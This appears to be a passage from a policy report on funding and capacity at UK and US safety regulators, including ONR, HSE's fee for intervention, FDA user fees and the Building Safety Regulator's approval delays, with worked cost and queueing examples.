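ONR bills monthly in arrears, and its charging powers do not let it build up working capital. It sends invoices about three weeks after the end of the month and allows 30 days for payment. It might therefore pay an inspector for work done in mid-April and not receive the company's payment for that work until about 20 June. With £98.5 million a year coming from industry, a 66-day delay means companies owe ONR about £18 million at any one time, even if they all pay on the due date.

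Loans from its sponsor department help ONR manage its finances. ONR can also borrow for capital investment, and believes its risk of having too little money to invest fell during 2025/26. But loans have to be repaid, and they seem better suited to buying an IT system than to employing trainees for work that may never arrive.

Hiring ahead of demand is the more serious problem. ONR's chair, Nicola Crauford, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025) that ONR could not charge the industry for developing future capability and needed separate funding for it. She also said ONR had adequate resources for its current work but not for a substantial increase in new nuclear projects.

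ONR can recover the cost of training that supports its present work, but it is harder to fund the staff it will need to assess companies that have not yet applied. If ONR hired 20 regulators two years early, at the roughly £114,000 per person it spent in 2021/22, it would need about £4.6 million before they were ready. Existing companies could reasonably object to paying for the assessment of a future competitor.

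Government grants are the simplest answer, because the public benefits from having a regulator ready in time. The government has provided £1.3 million for ONR and the Environment Agency to develop a framework for recognising other countries' reactor assessments. But a regulator that relies on grants to grow has to compete for money with everything else the government wants to fund, and full cost recovery was supposed to avoid that competition.

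### Little incentive to economise

A regulator that can recover all its costs has little financial reason to reduce them. If it cuts its spending by £1 million, it must pass the whole saving on to companies. The Treasury has recognised this problem. Beyond the Vote (2025) reports that, under a framework updated in November 2025, departments can count some efficiency savings in fee-funded services towards their savings targets if they also cut the fees.

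Some evidence suggests that the weak incentive matters. The National Audit Office found that only one of the seven services it reviewed had used efficiency savings to reduce its fees in the previous ten years. But the seven services were not a sample of safety regulators, and costs can rise for good reasons, such as higher pay for scarce specialists.

Hourly charging could also tempt a regulator to do unnecessary work. When HSE consulted in 2023 on extending full cost recovery to four more sectors, some respondents feared that it would start inspecting to raise revenue, or would target the companies most likely to pay without arguing. HSE replied that it inspects according to risk-based plans. It also keeps inspectors out of invoicing and debt collection.

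These safeguards seem adequate for individual inspectors, who gain nothing from a larger bill. But a manager with underused staff has more reason to find them chargeable work. Comparing the hours for similar cases from year to year would be a good way to check for this, and HSE's invoices already contain the data.

Conversely, a regulator without cost recovery may do too little. Before the change, HSE could charge some of these companies for its time only when it found a breach of the law, and those fees did not pay for a programme of planned inspections. HSE argued that it needed full cost recovery to visit companies before something went wrong.

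### The burden on small companies

An hourly charge does not vary with a company's ability to pay. A bill of £99,600 is a small expense for the owner of a large oil platform, but could be a serious one for a start-up with no income. A small company may even need more hours of assessment than a large one for the same technology, because it has less experience of writing safety cases.

In the 2023 consultation, critics argued that charges could harm emerging technologies such as hydrogen and carbon storage, and that small explosives businesses would struggle to pay the fees. Opinion was most evenly divided on wind and marine energy, where 11 of the 38 respondents opposed the proposal and 11 supported it or were neutral. HSE said it knew of no evidence from its other charging regimes that fees had stifled innovation or investment.

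HSE's reply is weak evidence, because a regulator seldom hears from companies that gave up before contacting it. Still, assessment fees are small compared with the cost of building most hazardous plants, so they probably stop few projects that would otherwise have succeeded. They are more likely to matter while a company is still looking for investors.

Because of the ban on cross-subsidy, a British regulator needs Parliament's approval to give a small company a discount at a larger company's expense, and ONR may not write off a charge out of sympathy. A taxpayer subsidy is possible, but the Treasury expects a plan for reaching full cost recovery within a reasonable period. Its approval form for new charges, the *Fees and Charges Template*, includes questions about this plan and how the department will finance any shortfall.

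### Depending on the companies for income

ONR gets 93% of its income from the companies it regulates, but an individual company has little power over ONR's finances. The charges are statutory, so a company cannot refuse to pay because it dislikes a decision, and it has no rival regulator to switch to. ONR also has no power to reduce one company's bill in return for cooperation.

The industry as a whole has more influence over the regulator than any single company does. If most companies left the country or stopped proposing new projects, the regulator would eventually have to shrink, and its managers know this. The risk is greater when there are only a few companies. A frontier AI regulator with three developers paying equal shares would lose a third of its income if one left, and would have to charge the other two 50% more to keep the same staff.

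Government funding has its own risks, because ministers who want an industry to grow can put pressure on a regulator through its budget. A regulator with both statutory charges and a public grant would be less vulnerable than one that depended on either alone.

### The review of ONR's funding

ONR was already looking for a better funding model when Crauford spoke to the Lords in July 2025. Fingleton's review later that year recommended a charging model that would give companies more certainty about costs and let ONR invest in its capability. The government accepted this recommendation in March 2026. It intends to let ONR keep surpluses, within limits still to be agreed with the industry, and to tie fees more closely to the inspector's expertise and the complexity of the case.

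Keeping a surplus would give ONR some working capital and let it hire earlier. However, ONR would have to charge companies more than it spent on them that year, so current companies would pay for future assessments. Capping the reserve and refunding anything above the cap would limit the unfairness. Relating fees to expertise would also change who pays. ONR's published example divides costs by days alone, so a company pays no more for a day of a rare specialist's time than for anyone else's.

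The reforms are at an early stage. ONR's board received a paper on the options in 2025/26, and in 2026/27 ONR plans to develop options for a phased redesign. Changing ONR's charging structure requires amending several pieces of legislation. Until that happens, ONR can improve its forecasts and explain its bills better, but it cannot build up the reserve it needs.

### How the American nuclear regulator charges

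The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must also recover about 100% of its budget from fees, not counting certain activities that the law excludes, as its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2025* explains. Its fiscal year 2026 budget is $971.5 million. The exclusions came to $152.1 million in the budget request, according to the NRC.

The NRC charges by the hour for specific services and also charges licence holders an annual fee. In March 2026 it expected to collect $189.4 million from service fees and $630.3 million, or 77% of the total, from annual fees, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026). This gives the NRC a steadier income than hourly charging alone would, because operators of existing reactors keep paying when applications are late.

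The NRC charges developers of advanced reactors a reduced hourly rate for certain work, as Congress required in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 (NRC, 2025). For 2026 the full rate is $337 an hour and the reduced rate is $154, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*. A 10,000-hour review would cost $1.54 million at the reduced rate instead of $3.37 million.

Taxpayers cover this discount, rather than the operators of existing reactors. The reduced rate leaves out certain overheads, which the NRC (2026) excludes from the amount it must recover in fees. These overheads were $19.6 million in the budget request, which also excluded $19.3 million for preparing to regulate advanced reactors, the kind of early investment that ONR struggles to fund. Parliament could exclude similar costs from fees in Britain if it were willing to fund them.

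The NRC holds initial high-level meetings for free but must charge once technical discussions begin. This seems a good compromise, because a newcomer can learn how the system works before paying for expert time.

In June 2026 the NRC also introduced fixed caps on service fees, according to Electric Energy Online (2026). Applicants now know the most they can be charged. But somebody else has to pay for any hours above the cap, and managers may press staff to finish before they reach it. A cap is safer if the regulator has a reserve for difficult cases and assessors do not have to justify each extra hour.

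### Drug fees and review deadlines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) links fees to speed more directly. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay a fee when they apply for drug approval, and the FDA commits to deadlines for its reviews. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year. The FDA usually aims to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority applications within six, and turning a drug down counts as meeting the deadline.

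The fees let the FDA hire more reviewers, and approvals became faster. The US General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

The evidence on safety is mixed. The same audit found that 3.10% of new drugs approved in the eight years before the Act were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.47% in the eight years after it. But within the second period, the rate rose from 1.56% for 1993–1996 to 5.34% for 1997–2000. Only a handful of drugs were withdrawn in each period, so a few more or fewer withdrawals would change these rates considerably. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt et al., 2005) found no statistically significant difference in safety withdrawals before and after the fees began.

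Comparing the periods before and after 1992 cannot separate the effect of the deadlines from the effects of everything else that changed. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) instead compares drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. If deadlines make reviewers rush, the first group should have more safety problems later.

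| Later problem | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before a deadline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The odds of a safety withdrawal were more than five times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. But the intervals are very wide, so the true effect could be small or enormous. FDA staff also disputed the study's data. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, published in 2012 by Carpenter and three other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

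Difficult applications may both take longer and be more likely to go wrong, so the pattern does not prove that rushing caused the problems. It is still a good reason to be careful with deadlines. It is much weaker evidence against industry funding, because a taxpayer-funded regulator could face the same deadlines.

The way the FDA's fees are renewed may give companies more direct influence. Congress has to renew the fee programme every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry beforehand. Companies can therefore regularly ask for faster reviews in return for their money. British safety case regulators charge under standing legal powers, so companies have less to bargain with.

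A new regulator could use fees to pay for enough assessors without promising a decision by a fixed date in return. If it needs deadlines, it should let assessors extend them for a stated technical reason. HSE's offshore procedure already allows later decision dates by agreement with the company. The regulator could also record how many approvals it grants in the last few weeks before a deadline, and check whether those cases later have more problems than others.

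## Fee for intervention: charging companies that break the law

Fee for intervention (FFI) is an hourly charge that HSE makes when it finds a business in serious breach of health and safety law. It is separate from the hourly charge for safety case assessment, which offshore operators and COMAH sites pay even if they have done nothing wrong. FFI covers work that is otherwise free, such as inspecting a factory or a building site. Before FFI began in October 2012, HSE charged for inspections only at sites that needed a licence or similar permission, according to *Triennial Review Report* (Temple, 2014), an independent review of HSE for the government.

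HSE's main justification was that businesses that break the law, not taxpayers, should pay for the resulting work. It also expected FFI to help make competition fairer between businesses that comply and those that don't, according to Local Government Lawyer's *HSE starts operating Fee for Intervention cost recovery scheme*. Temple found that few people disagreed with the principle. Most criticism was about how the fee might affect HSE's impartiality.

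### From inspection to invoice

A business owes a fee if it is breaking or has broken health and safety law and an inspector tells it so in writing. HSE's *What is fee for intervention?* defines a material breach as one the inspector considers serious enough to require a formal letter demanding action. Examples include failing to assess important risks, not providing suitable protective equipment, and giving workers tasks they are not competent to do, according to the law firm Gateley.

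The inspector's letter, called a notification of contravention, must name the law the inspector thinks the business broke, explain why, and tell the business that it owes a fee. A business that receives only advice pays nothing, even if the advice is in writing.

HSE charges for the entire visit during which the inspector found the breach, plus the time spent on reports, specialist advice, conversations with the business and its workers, and any enforcement action. The rate has been £188 an hour since April 2026, which is lower than HSE's COMAH and offshore rates.

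HSE generally sends invoices every two months, with a breakdown of each person's activities and hours, according to HSE's *Paying fee for intervention invoices*. The business has 30 days to pay, but may withhold any part it is challenging. It can first send HSE a query, then begin a formal dispute if it does not accept the answer.

Suppose an inspector visits a joinery workshop and finds a saw without a guard and too much wood dust in the air. The hours in this example are invented.

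| Work | Hours | Fee at £188 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting the workshop | 3 | £564 |
| Getting a specialist's advice on the dust | 1.5 | £282 |
| Writing the notification | 2.5 | £470 |
| Checking that the workshop has fixed both problems | 1 | £188 |
| Total | 8 | £1,504 |

If the inspector had decided that advice was enough, the workshop would have paid nothing. There is no smaller fee for a less serious breach, so the whole £1,504 depends on that decision.

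### How much FFI has raised

FFI income grew quickly at first. Temple put it at £2.7 million for the first six months, and the legal news service Out-Law reported that companies had paid almost £10.7 million by January 2014. HSE's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025) gives more recent figures.

| Period | Income | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| October 2012 to March 2013 | £2.7 million | £0.4 million |
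| April 2013 to January 2014 (by subtraction) | £8.0 million | £0.8 million |
| 2023/24 | £15.4 million | £1.3 million |
| 2024/25 | £17.2 million | £1.4 million |

The £17.2 million raised in 2024/25 was almost as much as HSE's £17.9 million income from offshore safety regulation, but only about 6% of HSE's total spending of £310 million. HSE had apparently expected more, since Temple understood that it would be short of about £20 million a year without FFI. Temple later became HSE's chair and told a UK Parliament committee that FFI income was broadly in line with expectations. That seems a little generous, since £17.2 million is below £20 million even before allowing for more than ten years of inflation.

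FFI has often cost more than it raised. HSE lost £1.9 million on it in the year before April 2019 and said the scheme had also run at a deficit in other recent years, according to British Safety Council's *HSE increases Fee For Intervention (FFI) charges by almost 20 per cent*. HSE responded by raising the hourly rate from £129 to £154. The deficits have since been much smaller, at £443,000 in 2023/24 and £162,000 (about 1% of costs) in 2024/25.

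HSE's accounts give the total income from FFI but not the average bill, so estimating the average takes some guesswork. HSE completed about 13,200 inspections in 2024/25. In a two-day campaign in Hull in November 2025, its inspectors found 19 of the 43 businesses they visited (44%) breaking the law (HSE, 2026). If the same share of the year's inspections had led to a fee, about 5,800 businesses would have paid about £3,000 each on average.

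This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because Hull may not be typical, some inspections fall outside FFI, and some of the income comes from investigating accidents. Still, a typical bill is probably in the thousands of pounds, which is small compared with a fine. Courts imposed more than £33 million in fines in HSE's cases in 2024/25, or about £140,000 per conviction.

### Does FFI give inspectors a reason to find breaches?

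HSE introduced FFI while its government funding was falling from £239 million in 2009/10 to £161 million in 2012/13. Many businesses therefore suspected that inspectors had an income target. Some told Temple they feared inspectors would pick established companies with good credit and look for technical breaches.

Temple thought it "a dangerous model" to link a regulator's funding to what businesses saw as fines. He argued that the danger came from goal-setting law, which requires inspectors to use their judgement. It is hard to dispute that a saw guard is missing, but people can disagree about whether a workshop has done everything reasonably practicable about dust. A business that loses such a dispute may believe the inspector wanted the money, even if the decision was right.

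He also pointed out that the fee can be smaller for a worse offence. That is reasonable when a charge is meant to recover costs, but it would be perverse for a penalty. An obvious breach takes little time to deal with, whereas a borderline one may need long discussions and a specialist. For example, a workshop that had removed its saw guards might pay for 4 hours (£752), while one that had tried hard to control dust but not quite succeeded might pay for 12 (£2,256).

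HSE says that FFI is cost recovery and not a penalty. It told Temple that the money goes first to the Treasury, which caps how much HSE can get back, and that its own monitoring had found that inspectors were still following its enforcement policy. Although the cap removes the incentive to raise more than that amount, HSE still has an incentive to reach it. However, Temple saw no substantial evidence that inspectors had changed their behaviour.

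There was better evidence that businesses had changed their behaviour. They told Temple they had become reluctant to ask for advice or prolong a visit in case the inspector found something chargeable. Their account calls for some caution because they were paying the fee. Temple also chaired EEF, the manufacturers' organisation, according to the UK Government, and manufacturers had paid about £4.2 million of the first £10.7 million in fees. But the complaint is plausible, and it matters because inspectors learn a lot from what companies choose to tell them.

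Temple recommended phasing FFI out unless HSE could break the link between the fees and its funding or show that the benefits outweighed the harm. He also accepted that HSE could not afford to lose the income without a replacement.

A separate panel reviewed the scheme's early operation and reached a more favourable conclusion in 2014. Alan Harding, a professor of public policy at Liverpool University, chaired it, and the other members came from the GMB trade union, the Federation of Small Businesses and the Department for Work and Pensions. Construction Management reported that the panel found no evidence that FFI had influenced enforcement decisions, and Out-Law reported that the panel found no "viable alternative" to the scheme.

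This is fairly weak evidence that the incentive did no harm, because the panel relied on HSE's research and did none of its own. The panel also said that definitive judgements were difficult after such a short time, according to LRB Consulting's *Fee for Intervention*. A better test would compare how often inspectors formally notified similar businesses of a breach before and after October 2012. If the rate jumped when the fee began, and the businesses were no more dangerous than before, the critics would have a much stronger case.

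FFI may also have made it harder for HSE to keep its staff. According to the solicitor Richard Voke, the union Prospect said HSE had lost experienced inspectors because of budget cuts and "difficulties caused by FFI", but did not explain the connection. Inspectors may have disliked having to defend a bill when they wanted to discuss safety, but Prospect's statement is too vague to show how many left for that reason.

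HSE's relations with business do not seem to have collapsed. In its 2024/25 feedback from dutyholders, 91% said the outcome of their visit was proportionate to the risks. That figure does not separate businesses that paid a fee from those that did not, so it is weak evidence of how the fee affects trust.

### The OCS case and independent disputes

A business that disputes an FFI invoice is often disputing whether it broke the law, not just how many hours the inspector worked. Until 2017, a panel of two HSE managers and one independent person appointed by HSE decided these disputes, according to Kennedys' *FFI scheme*.

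A business that lost a dispute could also have to pay for the time HSE spent considering it, at the same hourly rate, while a business that won could not charge HSE for its own time. At today's rate, ten hours of the panel's time would cost the joinery workshop £1,880, more than the original bill. Many businesses with small invoices would sensibly have paid even if they thought the inspector was wrong. No dispute had reached the panel when Temple wrote his review, but that was not good evidence that businesses accepted their bills.

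Temple called for an independent person to be involved urgently at the first formal stage. HSE agreed to fundamental changes only after a company took it to court. OCS Group UK, a facilities management company, received a notification of contravention in August 2014 and challenged both the decision and HSE's procedure. In 2016 Mr Justice Kerr let the case proceed, saying it was arguable that HSE was unlawfully "judge in its own cause", according to Temple Garden Chambers' *HSE’s Fee for Intervention Appeals process to be judicially reviewed* (2016). A barrister from those chambers represented OCS.

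HSE settled before the hearing, so the court never ruled on whether the old procedure was lawful, according to Temple Garden Chambers' *R (OCS Group UK Limited) v Health & Safety Executive* (2017). HSE agreed to introduce a "fully independent" process by 1 September 2017, according to Out-Law's *Disputes over Health and Safety Executive costs recovery will be settled independently*. OCS said in a statement on ResponseSource that it had never opposed FFI itself, only the way HSE handled disputes.

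The change dealt with the strongest legal objection to FFI, but an independent panel does not remove the financial incentive, because HSE still benefits from undisputed fees. A regulator that wants to charge for breaches would do better to set up independent appeals from the start and not charge companies for using them.

In 2025 HSE was looking at FFI again, aiming to make it fairer, more transparent and more proportionate to the breach, according to *HSE's 2025 agenda* (2025), an account of HSE's annual general meeting by the consultancy WorkNest. A fee proportionate to the breach would answer Temple's point about borderline cases, but it would also make FFI look more like a fine and less like cost recovery.

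### What FFI can do for a regulator's budget

FFI works best for a regulator that oversees a very large number of businesses and visits each one rarely. Charging every workshop in the country for inspections would be cumbersome and unpopular, and FFI at least makes offenders pay for the work they cause. The fees have funded a modest but useful share of HSE's work.

Fee for intervention recovers only the cost of dealing with businesses that broke the law, so the regulator needs another source of money for inspections that find no breach.

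The income also falls when compliance improves. If businesses committed a fifth fewer material breaches, HSE would lose about £3.4 million a year, based on 2024/25 FFI income. It would save some time on follow-up work, but it would still employ the same inspectors and have to visit businesses to check compliance. A regulator that relied heavily on FFI would therefore get into financial trouble as compliance improved.

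The bigger problem for a safety case regulator is that it has to pay for training and assessment before the activity starts, when there may be no breach to charge for. Under FFI, a competent company with a good safety case would pay nothing for the 300-hour assessment in the earlier example.

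## How to tell when a regulator has too little capacity

A regulator can have cash reserves and few vacancies and still be unable to judge the safety cases it receives. No single sign of too little capacity is reliable alone, but the signs tend to appear in a rough order, because staff take on extra work for a while before the quality of their decisions suffers.

### Six signs, and how each can mislead

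A shortage of capacity usually starts with unfilled posts in one discipline. A regulator should count its vacancies by discipline and record how long each post has been empty. The overall vacancy rate can hide a shortage, since a regulator with only 5% of its posts vacant may have no fire engineer. Managers can also remove a vacancy from the count by abolishing a post they cannot fill, so comparing the hours of work waiting in each discipline with the hours available from staff in that discipline also helps.

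Next, the regulator usually starts missing its deadlines for decisions. The best measure of this is the share of cases submitted in a given month that it decides on time. The average time for recent decisions is less informative because it leaves out every case still in the queue. A late decision may also be the company's fault, so the regulator should record how long it spent waiting for the company's answers. The regulator can also make its figures look better by rejecting incomplete cases on arrival or pressing companies to agree to extensions.

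Assessors under pressure to decide faster may check less of the evidence. This is hard to spot because decision times improve while the assessments get worse. A fall in hours per case is a warning, but hours also fall as assessors gain experience, as HSE found after the 2015 offshore regulations. To tell the difference, a regulator could have a second specialist reassess a few randomly chosen cases without seeing the original findings, and count the serious problems the first specialist missed.

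Managers may also move assessors from inspections to assessments, because companies are usually waiting for assessments but not for inspections. The regulator can measure this by the share of planned specialist inspections it carries out. Counting inspections can miss the problem if each visit gets shorter. Fewer inspections can also be sensible, as at the former Magnox power stations, where the hazards have changed.

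A regulator short of capacity may rely on a few people. To check, it can count the staff in each discipline who can lead an assessment unaided, and work out what share of the cases the busiest of them handles. A high share isn't always bad, because the hardest cases should go to the best expert. It is more worrying if work stops when that person takes a month's leave.

A regulator with too little capacity may also make decisions that are more cautious than the evidence warrants. An assessor without the time or knowledge to settle a question can always ask for another study or safety system, and will rarely get into trouble for it. Independent specialists could review a sample of these demands and estimate how much risk each one removed and at what cost. Companies' complaints are a poor substitute for this review, because companies have a reason to call any expensive demand excessive. Overcaution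 is also weak evidence of a staff shortage, since a fully staffed regulator can have an overcautious culture.

### How the Building Safety Regulator fell behind

Parliament created the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) after a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, killed 72 people in June 2017. Before then, developers could often choose who checked their designs, and could start building before the checks were complete. Since October 2023, nobody in England may start building a high-rise block of flats until BSR has approved the design, a stage called gateway 2. Most building work on existing blocks also needs BSR's approval. By law, BSR has 12 weeks to decide on a new building and 8 weeks to decide on work to an existing one, according to Westminster Brief's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026).

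HSE ran BSR until 27 January 2026, when it became a separate body, according to Edwin Coe's *The Government’s Annual Report 2026* (2026).

The Building Safety Regulator (BSR) did not employ most of the specialists it needed. For each application it borrowed a team from councils, fire services and private firms, typically a building inspector, a fire safety specialist and a structural engineer. In written evidence to Parliament in September 2025, BSR said it took five to six weeks on average to convene a team, so nearly half of the 12 weeks had passed before the assessment began.

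In October 2025 BSR's chair, Andy Roe, told the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee that the median time to a decision was 43 weeks, and 48 weeks in London. The backlog from the old system was 91 applications for about 33,000 homes. BSR made only a third of its decisions on time, according to Building Engineer's *Lords call for BSR reform*.

Approvals have since become much faster (Specification Online, *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments*, 2026; Building Safety Regulator, *Building control approval application data*, 2026).

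| New high-rise buildings | Median approval time | Share of decisions that were approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | 12 weeks | – |
| August 2025 | 43 weeks | 39% |
| 12 weeks to 1 August 2026 | 22 weeks | 91% |
| 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 | 20 weeks | 95% |

### What caused the 43-week wait

BSR has not published a breakdown of the 31 weeks by which the median exceeded the legal limit, but its evidence allows rough estimates.

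For new buildings, process was probably the largest cause of delay. Convening the teams took five or six of the 31 weeks. The borrowed specialists also had other jobs, and Roe said using part-time inspectors or fire engineers inevitably led to significant delays. Teams and developers often exchanged letters when they could have met, and in Roe's experience one meeting could often replace four weeks of correspondence.

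In August 2025 BSR opened an Innovation Unit with its own specialists to handle new buildings. The median time for those buildings has since fallen by 23 weeks. For remediation, such as replacing dangerous cladding, BSR changed its process later, and the median fell by only 12 weeks, from 44 in November 2025 to 32 a year later. The 23-week fall probably overstates the effect of the new process, because BSR also hired more staff and published better guidance during the same period.

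Roe also blamed a national shortage of specialists. Only about 450 building inspectors with the necessary qualification were available to do the work, because another 200 were in management. But the Innovation Unit planned to employ the equivalent of 27 full-time inspectors, or 6% of those available. The shortage made recruiting them harder, but it can't explain most of the delay to new buildings. The bigger problem was that BSR did not control its inspectors' time.

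The shortage probably matters more for work on existing buildings, because there is much more of that work. From April to June 2026, new buildings and conversions made up 57 of the 677 applications in the three main categories, according to the Building Safety Regulator (2026).

BSR had also underestimated its workload. It expected outside specialists to do more than three quarters of the work on each application, but its own staff did most of it. More applications arrived than BSR had forecast, and they took much longer to handle. In 2024 one private building control firm collapsed and another failed to register, which left BSR responsible for 50 partly built or nearly complete blocks. It could not obtain years of construction records for those blocks.

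Poor applications made the delays worse. BSR rejected 40% of applications at its first check, often because they lacked basic information that the law requires. Each later request for information could add several weeks. Some developers submitted computer models that showed smoke flowing into the fire exits.

BSR now says well-prepared applications progress about 50% faster than poor ones. If this means a good application takes two thirds as long, a poor one that took 43 weeks would have taken about 29 with good preparation. The 14 weeks saved would overlap with the time saved by a better process, because a poor application causes more delay when the team is slow to respond.

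Developers were only partly responsible for the poor applications. The government finished the detailed regulations about 12 months later than planned, so BSR's guidance on how to apply was late too. The Lords committee heard that applicants often did not know what a successful application looked like.

### What the Lords recommended and what BSR tried

In its December 2025 report, the Lords committee welcomed the closer scrutiny of building design but called the delays "unacceptable", according to Fire Safety Matters' *Building Safety Regulator delays “unacceptable” asserts House of Lords Committee* (2025). The committee found that BSR's guidance was unclear, that many applications contained basic errors, and that an ageing workforce of building inspectors was struggling to meet demand. Despite the shortage, BSR's teams were spending time on small jobs such as bathroom renovations.

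The committee wanted the government to exempt smaller works from BSR's approval process or create a simpler process for them, and to provide long-term funding for training inspectors. It also wanted BSR to have the same team assess similar buildings by the same developer. This seems an easy improvement, because a team that has assessed one tower will need less time to understand an almost identical one.

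BSR was already trying several remedies:

- It increased the Innovation Unit's building inspectors from the equivalent of nine full-time staff in October 2025. By the end of June 2026, it had the equivalent of 24 across that unit and its remediation team.
- It sent batches of 20 to 40 remediation applications to large engineering firms, with a member of its own staff overseeing the work.
- It let less qualified inspectors handle some work on existing buildings.
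- It planned to let developers start on foundations before it had approved the rest of the design.

Some developers offered to pay higher fees for better service, but Roe said money was not the main problem. BSR also warned that raising specialists' pay could draw them away from the councils and fire services it relies on. The government has made £70 million available to address the shortage of building safety staff, and in January 2026 it proposed changes to the oversight of smaller works, partly to free up regulatory resources (Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, 2026). By June it was consulting on a lighter process for work inside individual flats and for jobs such as replacing fire doors.

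### Are the latest figures as good as they look?

Decisions on new buildings now take less than half as long as they did in 2025, but the median is still eight weeks over the legal limit. Decisions on work to existing buildings take about four times as long as the law allows.

| Type of application | Legal limit | Median time, 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 | In progress, late June 2026 | In progress, 1 November 2026 |
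|---|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings and conversions | 12 weeks | 20 weeks | 138 | 183 |
| External remediation | 8 weeks | 32 weeks | 342 | 292 |
| Internal refurbishment | 8 weeks | 30 weeks | 952 | 1,116 |

The queue across these three categories grew by 11% in about four months. Part of the increase came from developers applying before a new levy took effect on 1 October. BSR received 64 applications for high-rise buildings in September, up from 17 in July. The levy is less likely to explain the growth in refurbishment cases, and BSR plans to put more staff on those.

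The approval rates also need careful reading because they leave out applications that BSR rejects as invalid or that developers withdraw. From April to June 2026, BSR decided 237 refurbishment applications and approved 73% of them, or about 173. Another 299 were invalid or withdrawn, so only 32% of all the applications BSR closed were approved. BSR may have been right to reject the invalid applications, but a building owner who has to reapply still has to wait.

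BSR says that older cases inflate its median time for remediation applications, and that those submitted in 2026 take 22 to 26 weeks. That comparison is too favourable to the newer cases because the 2026 figure leaves out applications that BSR has not yet decided. An application from early January that was still waiting on 1 November had already waited 43 weeks.

A shortfall can attract less attention when no builder is waiting, as in BSR's work on occupied high-rise blocks. The people responsible for these blocks have to show BSR how they manage the risks of fire and structural collapse, including through a safety case report. BSR aims to assess all the blocks over five years. It had 13,075 on its register in August 2025, so it needs to assess about 218 a month. It made its first decisions in January 2025 and had assessed 346 applications by the end of August, or about 43 a month. At that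 rate the job would take 25 years. BSR was just starting, so it will presumably speed up, but it also refused 268 of the 346, and many of those blocks will probably need more of its time.

It is too early to know whether BSR's faster approvals are as sound as its slow ones. By November 2026, no new building that had passed gateway 2 had reached the final assessment before people move in. If inspectors at that assessment find many serious flaws in designs that BSR approved quickly, its teams may have been checking too little.

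### What the nuclear reviews found

Successive reviews of nuclear regulation have emphasised different problems. The 2022 review of ONR found weaknesses in its corporate functions. In its interim report of August 2025, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce was more worried about losing experience through retirement, and considered temporarily boosting ONR's staffing. In its final report that November, the taskforce mostly blamed the regulatory system.

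In that report, Fingleton lists five main regulatory problems:

- too many regulators overseeing the same project
- decisions out of proportion to the risk
- laws that put process before outcomes
- slow and indecisive government departments
- weak incentives for companies to cut costs or challenge the regulator

A shortage of regulators is not on the list, although the review also made recommendations on pay and on using retired experts.

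Fingleton argues that regulators get blamed for an accident but receive little credit for a safe power station that opens on time. Officials therefore protect themselves with complex procedures, and can excuse a poor outcome by showing that they followed the process. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly, so companies have little financial reason to object.

If this is right, hiring more assessors could lengthen some delays. A single defence project can have as many as six regulators, with none in the lead. If each regulator asks for its own analysis, extra staff at one of them may ask more questions without speeding up the final decision.

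Most of Fingleton's main remedies therefore change who decides and how. He wants a lead regulator for each project and eventually a single commission to make major decisions. The government, not individual regulators, would set the national standard for tolerable risk. Companies would again use safety cases to run their sites, rather than write them just to get the regulator's approval. He also wants to merge the Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator into ONR, which would help with capacity by letting the two bodies share scarce specialists.

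The argument is plausible, but it is difficult to tell how much delay each problem causes. The review's main text does not cite the consultation responses or the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people could speak openly. The government had also asked the taskforce for radical reforms to speed up delivery without compromising safety, so the taskforce unsurprisingly looked hard for unnecessary process.

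There is also a serious objection on safety. The review acknowledges that Britain's nuclear sector has an excellent safety record, and some of the caution it criticises may have contributed to that record. A standard set by government would also give ministers who want reactors built more influence over safety. Fingleton expects safety to improve, because simpler processes would let regulators concentrate on the largest risks.

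ONR seems to accept part of the criticism of process, since it has shortened its technical guides and started to introduce the lead regulator model. On staffing, its chair thought in July 2025 that it could manage its current work but not a substantial increase in new nuclear projects.

The government has accepted all the review's recommendations. It has decided to move responsibility for ONR to the energy department, which may speed up decisions but makes the objection about ministers' influence more pressing. ONR's headcount fell in the year to March 2026 and showed no sign of a temporary staffing boost.

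Retirements and excessive process may well reinforce each other. An experienced assessor can decide that a calculation doesn't matter and leave it out of the sample. A newer colleague is more likely to follow the full procedure, because they have less experience to justify their decision if someone questions it. ONR could therefore lose capacity through retirements even if it replaced everyone who left.

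### When more assessors help

A regulator can find out what would shorten its delays by recording how long each stage took in 20 or 30 late cases. In this invented example, a typical case took 40 weeks, divided as follows.

| Where the time went | Weeks | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a specialist to become free | 16 | More assessors in that discipline, or fewer cases |
| Specialists examining the evidence | 5 | Better tools or more selective sampling |
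| Waiting for the company's answers | 12 | Better submissions and clearer guidance |
| Waiting for meetings and internal approval | 7 | A simpler process |

If the regulator hired enough specialists to eliminate the first wait, this case would still take 24 weeks. If all 16 weeks were spent waiting for a structural engineer, hiring fire engineers would save no time.

Where cases do wait for a specialist, a small change in the workload can make a large difference. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, one specialist handles cases that arrive at random and vary a lot in length. The average wait before the specialist starts a case is:

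Wait = S × b / (1 − b)

S is the average time a case takes, and b is the share of the specialist's time that cases fill. If cases take five working days on average and the specialist is busy 95% of the time, the average wait is 95 working days. If the number of cases falls by a tenth, the specialist is busy 85.5% of the time and the average wait falls to about 29 working days.

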